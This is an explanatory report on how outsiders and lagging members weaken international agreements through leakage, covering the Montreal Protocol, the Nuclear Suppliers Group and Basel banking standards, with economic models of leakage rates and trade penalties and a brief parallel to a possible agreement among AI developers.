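# How firms and countries outside an agreement weaken it: ozone, nuclear exports, banking and AI

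## How agreements bind companies and how outsiders weaken them

Some international agreements succeed only if private companies change what they make, sell or lend. Governments sign these agreements, but companies produce the chemicals, build the reactors and make the loans. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would work in much the same way, except that AI developers might make the commitments themselves. Companies that accept a limit usually have competitors, and any outside the agreement can take over the business that members give up. The restricted activity then continues elsewhere, which economists call leakage.

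A member is a country or company that has accepted an agreement's obligations, and an outsider is one that has not. In treaties, the usual terms are party and non-party. Three older regimes, on ozone, nuclear exports and banking, provide records of how members and outsiders interact.

### Three regimes and the companies under them

The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. The duty falls on states. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), "each Party shall ensure" that its production and its consumption of the listed chemicals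 stay below a set percentage of a base year, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Each government chooses how to meet these limits. Governments used taxes, production quotas, import quotas, manufacturing licences, outright bans and voluntary deals with industry, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries. The Protocol therefore affected CFC makers through national measures such as taxes and quotas. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of these chemicals a year, and goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved them.

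The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. It first met in London in 1975, after India's nuclear test the year before had shown that technology sold for peaceful purposes could serve a weapons programme. Its guidelines cover goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and lasers, which also have ordinary industrial buyers. Since 1992 members have required full-scope safeguards for new exports of specially designed nuclear goods to states without nuclear weapons. This means that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all the nuclear material in the country, not just the item supplied. The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the group's own account, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission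 of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members commit to apply them through national legislation, and each government decides alone on each export licence. A reactor vendor therefore needs a licence that its own government can refuse. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Commission handles exports of equipment and material, the Department of Energy handles technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods.

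The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) sets standards for banks, the most familiar of which concern capital, roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The Committee has 45 members, all central banks or supervisory authorities, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. The Committee's decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, but members commit to putting the standards into their domestic rules within the Committee's timeframe. The Committee expects members and their internationally active banks to implement the standards in full. A standard constrains a bank when its national authority writes it into law or regulation and its supervisor checks the bank's balance sheet.

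Binding treaties, voluntary guidelines and non-binding standards all come to bind companies through national law. This is their weak point, because a company in a country that has not passed such a law has no legal duty to comply.

A membership list doesn't fully show who is outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 116 had ratified its 1990 London amendment, which added further chemicals. A country could thus be a party for the main CFCs and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride. A non-party that proves full compliance can also escape the trade bans that parties apply to other non-parties. In the nuclear case, a government may declare that it will follow the guidelines without joining the group, though according to the IAEA circular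 neither the group nor its members verify such declarations. Because members also apply the guidelines to exports to each other, the outsiders that matter most for leakage are those able to supply nuclear goods, rather than those that only buy them.

### Leakage and the leakage rate

The standard definition of leakage comes from climate policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any restricted activity. Suppose members cut 100 units of production and outsiders add 33 units because of the cut. The leakage rate is 33%, and world production falls by 67 units. At a rate of 100%, world production doesn't change, and above 100% it rises. Some climate models produced rates that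 high, but the IPCC cited other studies that found such rates unlikely under real conditions.

The words "because of the cut" in that definition exclude growth that would have happened anyway. An older glossary in the IPCC's *Working Group III* report likewise counts only the outside increase "above their baseline levels", the baseline being what outsiders would have done without an agreement. If outside production rises from 200 units to 260 while members cut theirs by 100, but outsiders would have reached 227 anyway, only 33 of the 60 extra units are leakage. Dividing all 60 by 100 would give a rate of 60% instead of 33%. The *leakage effect* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the United Nations' biodiversity panel, also measures the members' reduction against a baseline. If members' output would have fallen by 20 units without the agreement, the agreement accounts for 80, and the rate becomes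 33 divided by 80, or about 41%. Nobody can observe either baseline, so every published leakage rate relies on an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

The ratio also counts every unit equally, wherever the activity moves. This is nearly right for ozone, because a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whichever country it comes from. For bank loans, it depends on the rule's purpose. A loan that moves to a competitor undermines a rule meant to reduce credit in the economy, but not one meant to make a single bank safer. A percentage is of little use for nuclear goods, because one enrichment plant from an outside supplier may matter more than dozens of refusals by members.

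### Five routes

The simplest way for outsiders to weaken an agreement is to expand in a market where they already operate. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) examines this in Britain, where regulators set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank under their authority. These requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not the branches of foreign banks. When requirements tightened, the regulated banks lent less and the branches lent more, which offset about one-third of the initial cut in lending. Outsiders can also weaken an agreement by consuming more. In the IPCC's account of fossil fuels, lower demand among members pushes down the world price, and countries without limits then burn more.

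In relocation, a member's own company moves business outside the agreement. A CFC producer could in principle have closed a plant in a party, opened another in a non-party and shipped the product home. The OECD reported very few documented cases of this and took their rarity as a sign that the efforts to widen membership, including trade bans, had worked. That is plausible, but companies don't have to explain why they build a plant abroad, so some relocation could have escaped notice. A banking group can relocate a loan without moving anything physical, by transferring it from its regulated subsidiary to its unregulated branch. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found both such transfers and competition from rival banks. Regulators could require each foreign bank to operate either as a branch or as a subsidiary, which would leave it no sister company to shift loans to, but the researchers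 concluded that leakage would continue through competition between banks.

Sometimes a buyer weakens an agreement by switching suppliers. Nuclear sales are few and each one needs a licence, so a government that one supplier turns down can go to another. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the other members, who undertake not to approve the same transfer without first consulting it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this a "no undercut" policy, but a member that has consulted is still free to sell. Suppliers outside the group have no duty to consult. Members also undertook to try to keep indirect supply through third countries from undermining the safeguards condition, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. A switched order and an outsider's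 expansion are often the same sale, so an estimate of leakage should count it once.

Late adopters are harder to classify. They have endorsed a standard, so they are members on paper, but they apply it later than others or in weaker form. The Basel standards leave room for this because they bind no bank until a national authority enacts them. If two countries endorse the same capital rule and one enacts it three years after the other, the later country's banks can compete for those three years under looser terms, as an outsider's banks would. The BCBS charter tasks the Committee with monitoring whether implementation is timely and consistent, to contribute to a "level playing field" among internationally active banks.

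Members can also weaken an agreement by loosening their own rules for fear of losing business, even before outsiders sell anything more. The leakage rate does not measure this effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, nervous members cut 60 units instead of 100, and outsiders add 20. The rate is still 33%, but the net reduction falls from 67 units to 40. This fear is hard to document because governments seldom give it as their reason and usually have others to offer. Commercial worry also shaped the Montreal rules, but it made them broader. According to the OECD, negotiators debated whether to limit production or consumption, and chose both so that no region would gain a disproportionate advantage.

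### Cheating and permitted growth

Cheating by members also puts restricted goods on the market and is easy to mistake for leakage to outsiders. Russia, a party to the Montreal Protocol with a large production sector, was out of compliance in 1996. Smugglers meanwhile moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, and traders could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the controls did not cover. All of this breached either obligations that states had accepted or the national laws that implemented them, so inspectors, customs officers and the treaty's compliance committee could act on it. An outsider that makes CFCs has no such obligation, so members who want to influence it have to offer it something or use a trade measure, meaning a ban, tariff, licence or market-access condition on trade with outsiders.

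The other is growth under a grace period, the extra time an agreement gives some parties before its limits bind them. The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) to delay compliance for ten years. Growth of this kind can be mistaken for leakage. In the OECD study's figures, China's consumption of these chemicals, weighted by their power to destroy ozone, rose from 46,600 tons in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994, while that of the European Community, later the Union, fell from 343,000 to 39,700. Dividing the Chinese rise by the European fall gives about 15%, but this is not a leakage rate, because the Protocol permitted China's growth once it had joined. China had made its membership conditional on financial help, which other governments agreed to provide in 1990. Negotiators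 had also expected consumption to climb in developing countries as rising incomes allowed millions more people to buy refrigerators.

A grace period differs from late adoption in that the agreement permits the delay. Either kind of delay can draw business away from countries already bound by the limit, so the commercial effect may look the same in the data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

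No single source of evidence establishes how large leakage was or what limited it. The OECD judged it impossible to separate the effect of the ozone trade bans from that of the money offered to developing countries, because both gave governments a reason to join at about the same time. Models can in theory separate such causes, but the IPCC noted that their estimates of carbon leakage range widely.

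| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | How leakage varies with prices, costs and the number of outsiders | How much leakage took place |
| Production and trade records | Where reported output and sales rose or fell | What outsiders would have made anyway; smuggled goods |
| Air measurements | Emissions that no government reported | The motive, or by themselves the company responsible |
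| Case histories of nuclear sales | Who supplied whom, and sometimes after whose refusal | How common such sales were; sales that controls deterred |
| Bank lending data | How lenders outside a rule respond when it tightens for others | Whether other industries would respond as strongly |
| Basel adoption records | When each country applied a standard, and how fully | Whether business moved as a result |
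| Statistical and comparative studies of trade penalties | Whether penalties go together with joining or complying | The effect of a penalty apart from aid and other pressures, unless the study can isolate it |
| AI market and chip data | Which outsiders could expand, and how far behind they are | How they would respond to a limit on members |

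## Economic models of leakage and of penalties on outsiders

The simplest economic models of leakage give a formula for the leakage rate using only supply and demand. Other models treat joining an agreement as a choice each government makes after seeing what the others have done, and calculate how large a penalty on outsiders would be needed to change that choice.

### A formula for the leakage rate

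Suppose an agreement fixes its members' total output of a good at M units. Outsiders produce S units, and buyers worldwide purchase Q units. When the world price rises, S increases and Q falls. The price settles where M + S = Q.

If members now cut M by one unit, buyers at the old price want one unit more than producers supply. The price rises until that gap closes. Outsiders close part of it by producing more, and buyers close the rest by using less. The leakage rate is the part that outsiders close, and it depends on:

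- s, the outsiders' share of world output before the cut;
- E, the outsiders' supply elasticity, meaning the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%;
- D, the size of the demand elasticity, meaning the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

When the price rises by 1%, outsiders add output equal to sE percent of the world total, and buyers give up D percent of it. Together they close a gap of sE + D percent. The outsiders' part, divided by the whole, is the leakage rate:

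L = sE / (sE + D)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive a more general version for oil, in which the supply elasticity is the average of all producers' elasticities, weighted by market share. A producer whose output doesn't respond to the price has an elasticity of zero, so if an agreement fixes the members' output, only the outsiders' term, sE, remains.

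If E = 2, D = 0.5 and outsiders make 10 of the world's 100 units, a one-unit cut by members raises the price by about 1.43%. Outsiders respond by raising output 2.86%, or 0.29 of a unit, and buyers consume 0.71 of a unit less, so the leakage rate is about 29%. If outsiders start with 30 units, the rate is about 55%.

| Outsiders' supply elasticity (D = 0.5 throughout) | Outsiders make 10% of output | 30% | 60% |
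|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (they can barely expand) | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| 2 | 29% | 55% | 71% |
| 5 (they can expand easily) | 50% | 75% | 86% |

The formula applies to small cuts. As members cut more, the outsiders' share grows, so if the elasticities stay the same, a larger share of each further cut leaks, and leakage that starts modest can become large. The leakage rate reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price altogether or outsiders can expand without limit at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider neither plausible for oil.

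An agreement can increase total harm even when leakage is below 100%, if the outsiders' product is more harmful per unit. To account for this, Prest and colleagues multiplied the oil leakage rate by the emissions of the replacement barrels, and ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and types of oil. Removing a barrel lowered world emissions in nearly 99% of the simulations. In the central estimates, the net saving was 40–50% of that barrel's own emissions.

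### Why leakage grows with time

Outsiders need time to build plants or open oil fields, so their supply elasticity is low at first and rises later. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how oil companies responded to 84 reforms of production taxes between 2000 and 2019. A tax increase of one percentage point reduced exploration spending by 2.6%. Output changed at unconventional deposits such as shale but not at existing conventional fields.

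Ahlvik and colleagues then simulated an extra royalty of 20 percentage points on oil production in OECD countries only. In the first five years, extra production elsewhere, mostly of unconventional oil, offset 16–37% of the OECD's reduction. By the end of the century, after outsiders had explored and developed new fields, the offset was 58–82%. The higher figure in each range assumes a demand elasticity of 0.2 and the lower one 0.5, which is consistent with the formula. The simulation leaves out natural gas, consumers' growing ability to find substitutes, and strategic behaviour by producers. Ahlvik and colleagues think including these could lower the leakage rates.

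Many oil companies work in several countries and could have moved their exploration away from a country that raised its tax. Ahlvik and colleagues found no evidence in their tax data that such moves explained their results. In the simulation, leakage comes from the higher world price, which makes new fields outside the OECD worth developing for any company.

### When members cut consumption

Members can also agree to use less of a good rather than make less of it. The price then falls, and outsiders buy more. If u is the outsiders' share of consumption and E is now the supply elasticity of all the world's producers, the leakage rate becomes uD / (uD + E). With u = 0.3, D = 0.5 and E = 2, it is only 7%, because producers cut output sharply when the price falls. If they hardly cut output, with E = 0.1, the rate is 60%.

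Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, criticizes policymakers for raising leakage as an objection to limits on production but overlooking it when they limit consumption. He proposes limiting both, as the Montreal Protocol does. Cutting production pushes the world price up and cutting consumption pushes it down, so if members cut both by the same number of units, the effects cancel and outsiders have no new reason to produce or consume more.

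### Simulated carbon leakage and border charges

Climate policy has produced the largest collection of simulated leakage rates. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several computable general equilibrium models, which simulate all the main markets of the world economy at once. In each, a coalition of developed countries cut its emissions enough to lower the world total by 10%. Leakage arose both because makers of energy-intensive goods lost business to foreign competitors that paid no carbon price, and because lower demand for fossil fuels in the coalition made those fuels cheaper elsewhere.

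The modellers then added a border carbon adjustment. This charges importers roughly in proportion to the emissions from making the goods, and refunds the carbon costs of exporters that sell to countries without a carbon policy.

| | Without the border charge | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate, range across models | 5–19% | 2–12% |
| Leakage rate, mean | 12% | 8% |
| Fall in the coalition's energy-intensive output, mean | 2.8% | 1% |
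| Economic losses in the coalition compared with those outside | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The charge removed about a third of the leakage on average. It applies to traded goods, so it does little to reduce leakage from the cheaper fuel that outsiders burn at home. It did more to shift costs onto outsiders than to reduce emissions, and Böhringer and colleagues warned that this pressure might push outsiders to cooperate or might start a trade conflict. The European Union has since added such a charge to its carbon market. *The Global Trade and Environmental Effects of Carbon Border Tariffs* (2026), a simulation covering ten world regions, finds significant leakage from the carbon market without the charge. The simulation does not measure how trade has actually responded to the charge, which is a statistical question.

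The models in the 2012 comparison used the same base data and harmonised assumptions, yet the highest leakage rate was nearly four times the lowest. The spread must therefore come mainly from how each model represents the responses of producers, traders and consumers. In Ahlvik and colleagues' oil simulation, for example, lowering the demand elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 more than doubles the short-term leakage rate.

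Assumptions about the good itself can matter even more. In the economist Harold Hotelling's old model of exhaustible resources, owners eventually extract everything they have, so a higher price can change only the timing, and long-run leakage is zero. Prest and colleagues reject this model because the evidence is weak and cheap alternatives could leave some oil in the ground for good. Modellers also differ on which responses to include. *The case for carbon leakage and border adjustments* (Cameron and Baudry, 2023) reviewed the literature and found a third channel, innovation, alongside competition and energy prices.

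The leakage rates of 12% for carbon and more than 50% for oil are compatible, because the carbon model simulates a limit on emissions and the oil model simulates a tax on production, over a different period. Neither rate is a sensible default for other industries.

### The two effects of a trade ban

A trade ban goes further than a border charge, and its effects depend on which way the goods were moving.

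If members ban imports from outsiders, cutting production still raises the price in their own market, but outsiders can't sell there and so have no reason to expand. Outsiders that used to export to members must find buyers elsewhere, which lowers their prices and profits. Consumption outside the agreement may then rise because the good is cheaper there. The ban also creates a price gap between the two markets, and a wider gap makes smuggling more profitable.

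An export ban stops members from supplying outsiders. The good becomes scarcer and more expensive outside, which gives a country that can't make it a strong reason to join. But the higher price also rewards any outsider who can make it. Applying the leakage formula to the outside market alone gives a rough estimate of this effect. If outsiders make 30% of what they use, then with E = 2 and D = 0.5 their producers replace about 55% of each unit that members stop sending. If they make none, the formula gives zero, but that no longer holds once an outsider builds a plant.

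The royalty in Ahlvik and colleagues' simulation raises prices outside the coalition much as an export ban would, and the outside response grows for decades. An export ban may therefore put the most pressure on outsiders in its early years. Once a country has built its own industry, the ban puts little pressure on it, and joining the coalition would hurt that industry. For AI, much depends on the catch-up time, the months outsiders need to reach the level at which members have stopped.

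### A joining game

So far the membership has stayed fixed. To see how a trade penalty might change it, imagine N identical countries that trade equally with one another, of which n have joined. A country that stays out loses trade with the members. If losing trade with everyone would cost it b, losing trade with n members costs it b·n/N. Joining has a net cost of c, which is the expense of complying minus whatever the country gains from its own compliance. It gains from other countries' efforts whether it joins or not, so those don't affect the choice. The country joins if

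b·n/N > c

With N = 100, b = 10 and c = 3, a country facing 10 members loses 1 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it stays out. With 30 members, the two losses are equal. Above 30, a country loses more by staying out than by joining, and each new member increases the loss from staying out, so every country eventually joins. Below 30, existing members would also do better outside, so they leave until none remain. In general, the tipping point is n = cN/b, where n is the number of members.

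A payment to countries that join lowers their net cost. If it reduces c from 3 to 2, the tipping point falls from 30 countries to 20. Once more than 30 have joined, the trade loss alone keeps them in. Without a trade penalty, the payment would have to cover every country's full cost of 3 indefinitely.

Real countries differ, which can make it easier for an agreement to get started. Suppose that 20 countries join whatever the others do, perhaps because they suffer most from the problem. Staying out now costs the others 2. If 15 of them face a joining cost of only 1.5, they join too, which raises the membership to 35 and the loss from staying out to 3.5. The remaining 65, whose joining cost is 3, then join as well. Countries also differ in size. One that buys a fifth of everyone's exports counts for as much in this calculation as 20 average ones, so an agreement without it may never reach the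 tipping point.

### Barrett's model of trade sanctions

Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, analysed this problem for a global public good, such as a stable climate, which benefits every country whether or not it has paid. His model assumes segmented markets, meaning that firms can treat each country's market separately. He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may be able to sustain full cooperation. The threat has to come with a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only when enough countries have joined. The clause protects early members, since no country has to bear the cost of complying, or of punishing outsiders, until enough others have joined for the penalty to work.

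If the threat succeeds, every country joins and nobody restricts any trade. It is therefore hard to tell whether a ban that members never had to enforce was very effective or posed no threat to anyone.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that without sanctions, a government's best choice may be to stay out of an agreement whatever the others do. This is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's self-interest leaves all of them worse off. With sanctions, each government prefers to join if enough others do, so joining becomes a coordination problem. That is easier to solve, although governments still have to make sure that members keep their promises.

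He is much less hopeful about payments on their own. Where countries must enforce an agreement themselves, he argues, compensation has almost no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. In the Montreal Protocol it mainly added a second task, keeping rich countries paying poor ones. This fits the joining game if the trade penalty is the main reason countries join and the payment only helps membership reach the tipping point.

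### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, quantified a similar idea. If every country acts only in its own interest, each sets a carbon price that reflects only its own share of the damage from emissions. With ten equal countries, the average price is a tenth of the efficient one, and with countries of their actual sizes it is about 12%. Groups that form without penalties on outsiders don't do much better, because a larger group requires more of each member, and each member saves more by leaving. In a simple version of the model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

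Nordhaus's proposed club has two rules. Members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and they charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He found that a tariff based on the carbon in each product did little to make countries join, though it would seem fairer, because much of a country's emissions come from producing things it doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

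Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions and covers a single period. He tested target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide with tariffs from 0 to 10%, which gave 44 combinations. He assumed that governments maximise national income, that outsiders don't retaliate and that members don't pay one another. He excluded payments because a majority can always redivide them. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and under any other division some pair can also gain by making a new deal. He counted a set of members as stable only if no group of regions could gain by switching sides.

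One example is the choice the United States faces when the target price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Trade effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
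| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining costs the country $8.2 billion if members put no tariff on outsiders, but gains it $44.1 billion if they do. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs it levies on the remaining outsiders as a member. But the $15.6 billion it saves by escaping members' tariffs would alone outweigh the cost of joining.

No region joined in any simulation with a zero tariff. Even when Nordhaus started with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, it collapsed every time without a penalty on outsiders. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5% secured over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the penalty, and with medium tariffs the average world carbon price was lower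 than with a target of $50. In six of the 44 combinations of target price and tariff, regions kept joining and leaving, and no stable coalition formed.

The failure at $100 shows that a fixed penalty stops working once the target is high enough. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, but the tariff's harm to an outsider stays the same. In the joining game, this means c grows while b stays the same. If c doubles from 3 to 6, the tipping point moves from 30 countries to 60, and if c passes 10, no number of members is enough. An agreement that requires more of its members therefore needs a heavier penalty or a cheaper way to comply.

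### Credibility, retaliation and cost

A threat works only if outsiders believe that members will carry it out, and punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. He argues that small tariffs are different, because a country that levies one can gain while its trading partners lose. In his model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1% and lowers Chinese income by 0.018%. If members gain from such tariffs, they have their own reason to carry out the threat.

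This argument doesn't apply to bans. A government that bans an import collects no tariff on it, and its consumers lose a supplier. If it bans an export, its companies lose customers. These costs are largest when many countries are still outside the agreement, which is also when the threat is most needed. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepted that a climate treaty needs enforcement, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate, linked agreements on individual gases instead.

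Retaliation weakens Nordhaus's result most directly, because he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. He proposed changing international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing those tariffs would have little reason to agree. Suppose that in the joining game, outsiders penalise members as heavily as members penalise them. With b = 10 and c = 3, a country now joins only if 10·n/100 is greater than 3 + 10·(100 − n)/100, and the tipping point rises from 30 countries to 65. Altiorem, an online research library, summarises a more elaborate model with the same pattern, in which sanctions stabilise large coalitions but retaliation can break up small ones.

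An embargo can also fail without any retaliation. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

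Nordhaus described his results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. He warned that tying climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate, and said governments should do it only if the climate benefits are clearly worth that danger. His single-period model also leaves out how a club would cope with carbon prices that rise over time, which he addressed in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021). Governments launched a Climate Club at the COP28 climate conference, but it has so far not penalized outsiders. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency, describes it as a forum for exchange on cutting industrial emissions.

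## Ozone: what production, trade and air measurements show

Producers outside the Montreal Protocol had only six months to sell CFCs to countries already bound by its limits. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, sets out the original timetable. Governments signed the agreement in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Parties had to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989 and stop importing CFCs from non-parties from January 1990. The first cut, of 20%, was not due until July 1993. Anyone planning a CFC plant in a non-party in 1987 could see that the largest export markets might close before the plant had paid for itself.

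The limit on each party's consumption also restricted outsiders. Imports count towards it, so a party already at its limit could import another tonne only if it made one less or exported one more. An outside producer could take sales from a party's own manufacturers, but it couldn't raise the total the party was allowed to use. Outsiders could therefore expand mainly by using more CFCs at home or by exporting goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. The Protocol's definition of consumption leaves out CFCs inside finished products.

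### CFC use in China, India and South Korea

China, India and South Korea joined late, and all three used more CFCs in 1994 than in 1986. The Ozone Secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) collects the figures that governments report. UNEP's *Consumption of controlled substances* covers 1986 and every year from 1989, but not 1987, when the agreement was signed, or 1988. The figures below cover the five main CFCs, in tonnes weighted by their power to destroy ozone. Bold figures are from years when the country was certainly not a party.

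| | 1986 | 1989–1993, in order | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | **29,237** | **34,783**; **41,829**; 50,263; 57,045; 66,283 | 70,779 | 75,291 | 47,089 | 51,076 | June 1991 |
| India | **2,202** | **4,358**; 4,501; 5,277 (three of the five years) | 6,387 | 6,402 | 6,937 | 6,703 | June 1992 |
| South Korea | **8,529** | **24,126**; 19,605; 8,728 (three of the five years) | 10,070 | 10,039 | 8,220 | 9,220 | 1992 |

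The date for China comes from LegaCarta's list of accessions, *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, and the date for India comes from Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

China's consumption rose 43% between 1986 and 1990, while it was outside the agreement. It kept rising for four years after China joined, as the grace period allowed. Consumption grew by about 41,500 tonnes between 1986 and 1994, of which 12,600 came by 1990, 8,400 in 1991 (the year China joined) and 20,500 after that. About half of the growth therefore came when China was a party, so that half can't count as leakage to a non-party.

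India's consumption roughly doubled before it joined. South Korea's nearly tripled, then fell back to about its 1986 level by 1993.

The OECD's 1997 study gives only the changes between 1986 and 1994: +95% for China, +193% for India and +15% for South Korea. These percentages combine non-party years with grace-period years, and they include halons as well as CFCs. For CFCs alone, UNEP's figures give +142%, +190% and +18%. Comparing only the two end years also hides South Korea's rise to its peak, the largest jump by any of the three countries while outside the agreement. Some of the early data were also unreliable. The OECD's table lists American consumption in 1994 as minus 91 tons, whereas UNEP now lists 72,534 tonnes of CFCs for that year.

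Use grew in some countries before they joined the agreement, but this growth was small compared with the reductions elsewhere. By 1990 the United States, the European Community and Japan were together using about 260,000 tonnes less than in 1986, while China was using 12,600 tonnes more. For India and South Korea, the last figures that certainly predate accession are 2,200 and 15,600 tonnes above their 1986 levels. The three increases add up to about 12% of the reduction.

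The leakage rate for these countries was probably lower, because much of this growth would have happened without an agreement. World production had already shifted once before any Protocol limit was in force. According to McDonald, companies that reported to an American industry association made 812,522 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, in 1974. Output fell below 600,000 tonnes in 1982, after the United States had banned most CFC aerosols, and was back to 806,476 tonnes by 1987, mainly because demand grew in other countries and for other uses. Between 1986 and 1987, reported output outside the United States and the European Community rose by 36%.

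### Production by non-parties

Consumption figures subtract exports, so they would not show the output of a plant built for export. Production figures would be a better test, but in 1989 UNEP kept governments' data confidential. Most of the remaining evidence for those years is scattered information about particular countries.

Taiwan, which is not a United Nations member, made no CFCs in the late 1980s. In November 1987, two months after the signing, its government removed eight CFCs from a list of products it was encouraging industry to make. McDonald reported that Formosa Plastics nevertheless planned to start production in 1989. South Korea did expand its output of ozone-depleting chemicals, from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, according to the OECD. Figures from around that date suggest that it consumed 19,600 to 24,100 tonnes of CFCs in 1990, so 52% would be 10,000 to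 12,500 tonnes, or less than 2% of what the reporting companies had made in 1987. South Korea still used much more than it made, so the new output mainly replaced imports.

On this evidence, non-parties did not take over production for the parties' markets. Some of them used more CFCs and produced more for their own use, but these records are not enough to determine how much of that growth the Protocol caused.

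### How Article 4 cut off trade

The bans are in Article 4 of the Protocol, which governments extended as they brought more chemicals under control.

| Trade with non-parties | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Banned | January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Banned | January 1993 |
| Imports of listed products containing them | Banned | Within a year of May 1992 |
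| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Not restricted | 1993 |
| Imports and exports of hydrofluorocarbons | To be banned | January 2033 |

The import ban kept producers outside the agreement from selling to their richest customers, while the export rule targeted buyers outside the agreement. From 1993, the original export rule barred developing countries that had joined from exporting to non-parties. Developed countries that had joined could still export to non-parties, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. If a developed country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party, its consumption was counted as 70 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes afterwards. To stay within the same limit, it would have to give up the sale or use 30 tonnes less at home.

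The OECD study points out that the accounting rule gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. They had a lot of business to protect. In 1987 the European Community exported about 110,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, or 29% of what it made. Later amendments replaced the rule with an export ban for all parties.

Cutting off supplies can also encourage a country to build its own plant, as the leakage formula suggested. Under Article 4, parties agreed to make that harder by discouraging exports of CFC production technology to non-parties and giving no new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting the equipment. Developing countries that had joined had less reason to build plants during the grace period, because a separate rule let developed countries produce up to 15% more than their own limits to supply them.

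The ban on products closed a gap left by the definition of consumption. Without the ban, a manufacturer could have filled refrigerators with CFCs in a non-party country and sold them freely to parties. The list of banned products covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are used to make foam. Governments never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added in 1990 and 1992. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start.

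The list restricted only what parties bought from non-parties, so it did not cover old equipment that rich parties sold to poor ones. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on CFCs. The parties recommended national controls on such trade but made no binding commitment.

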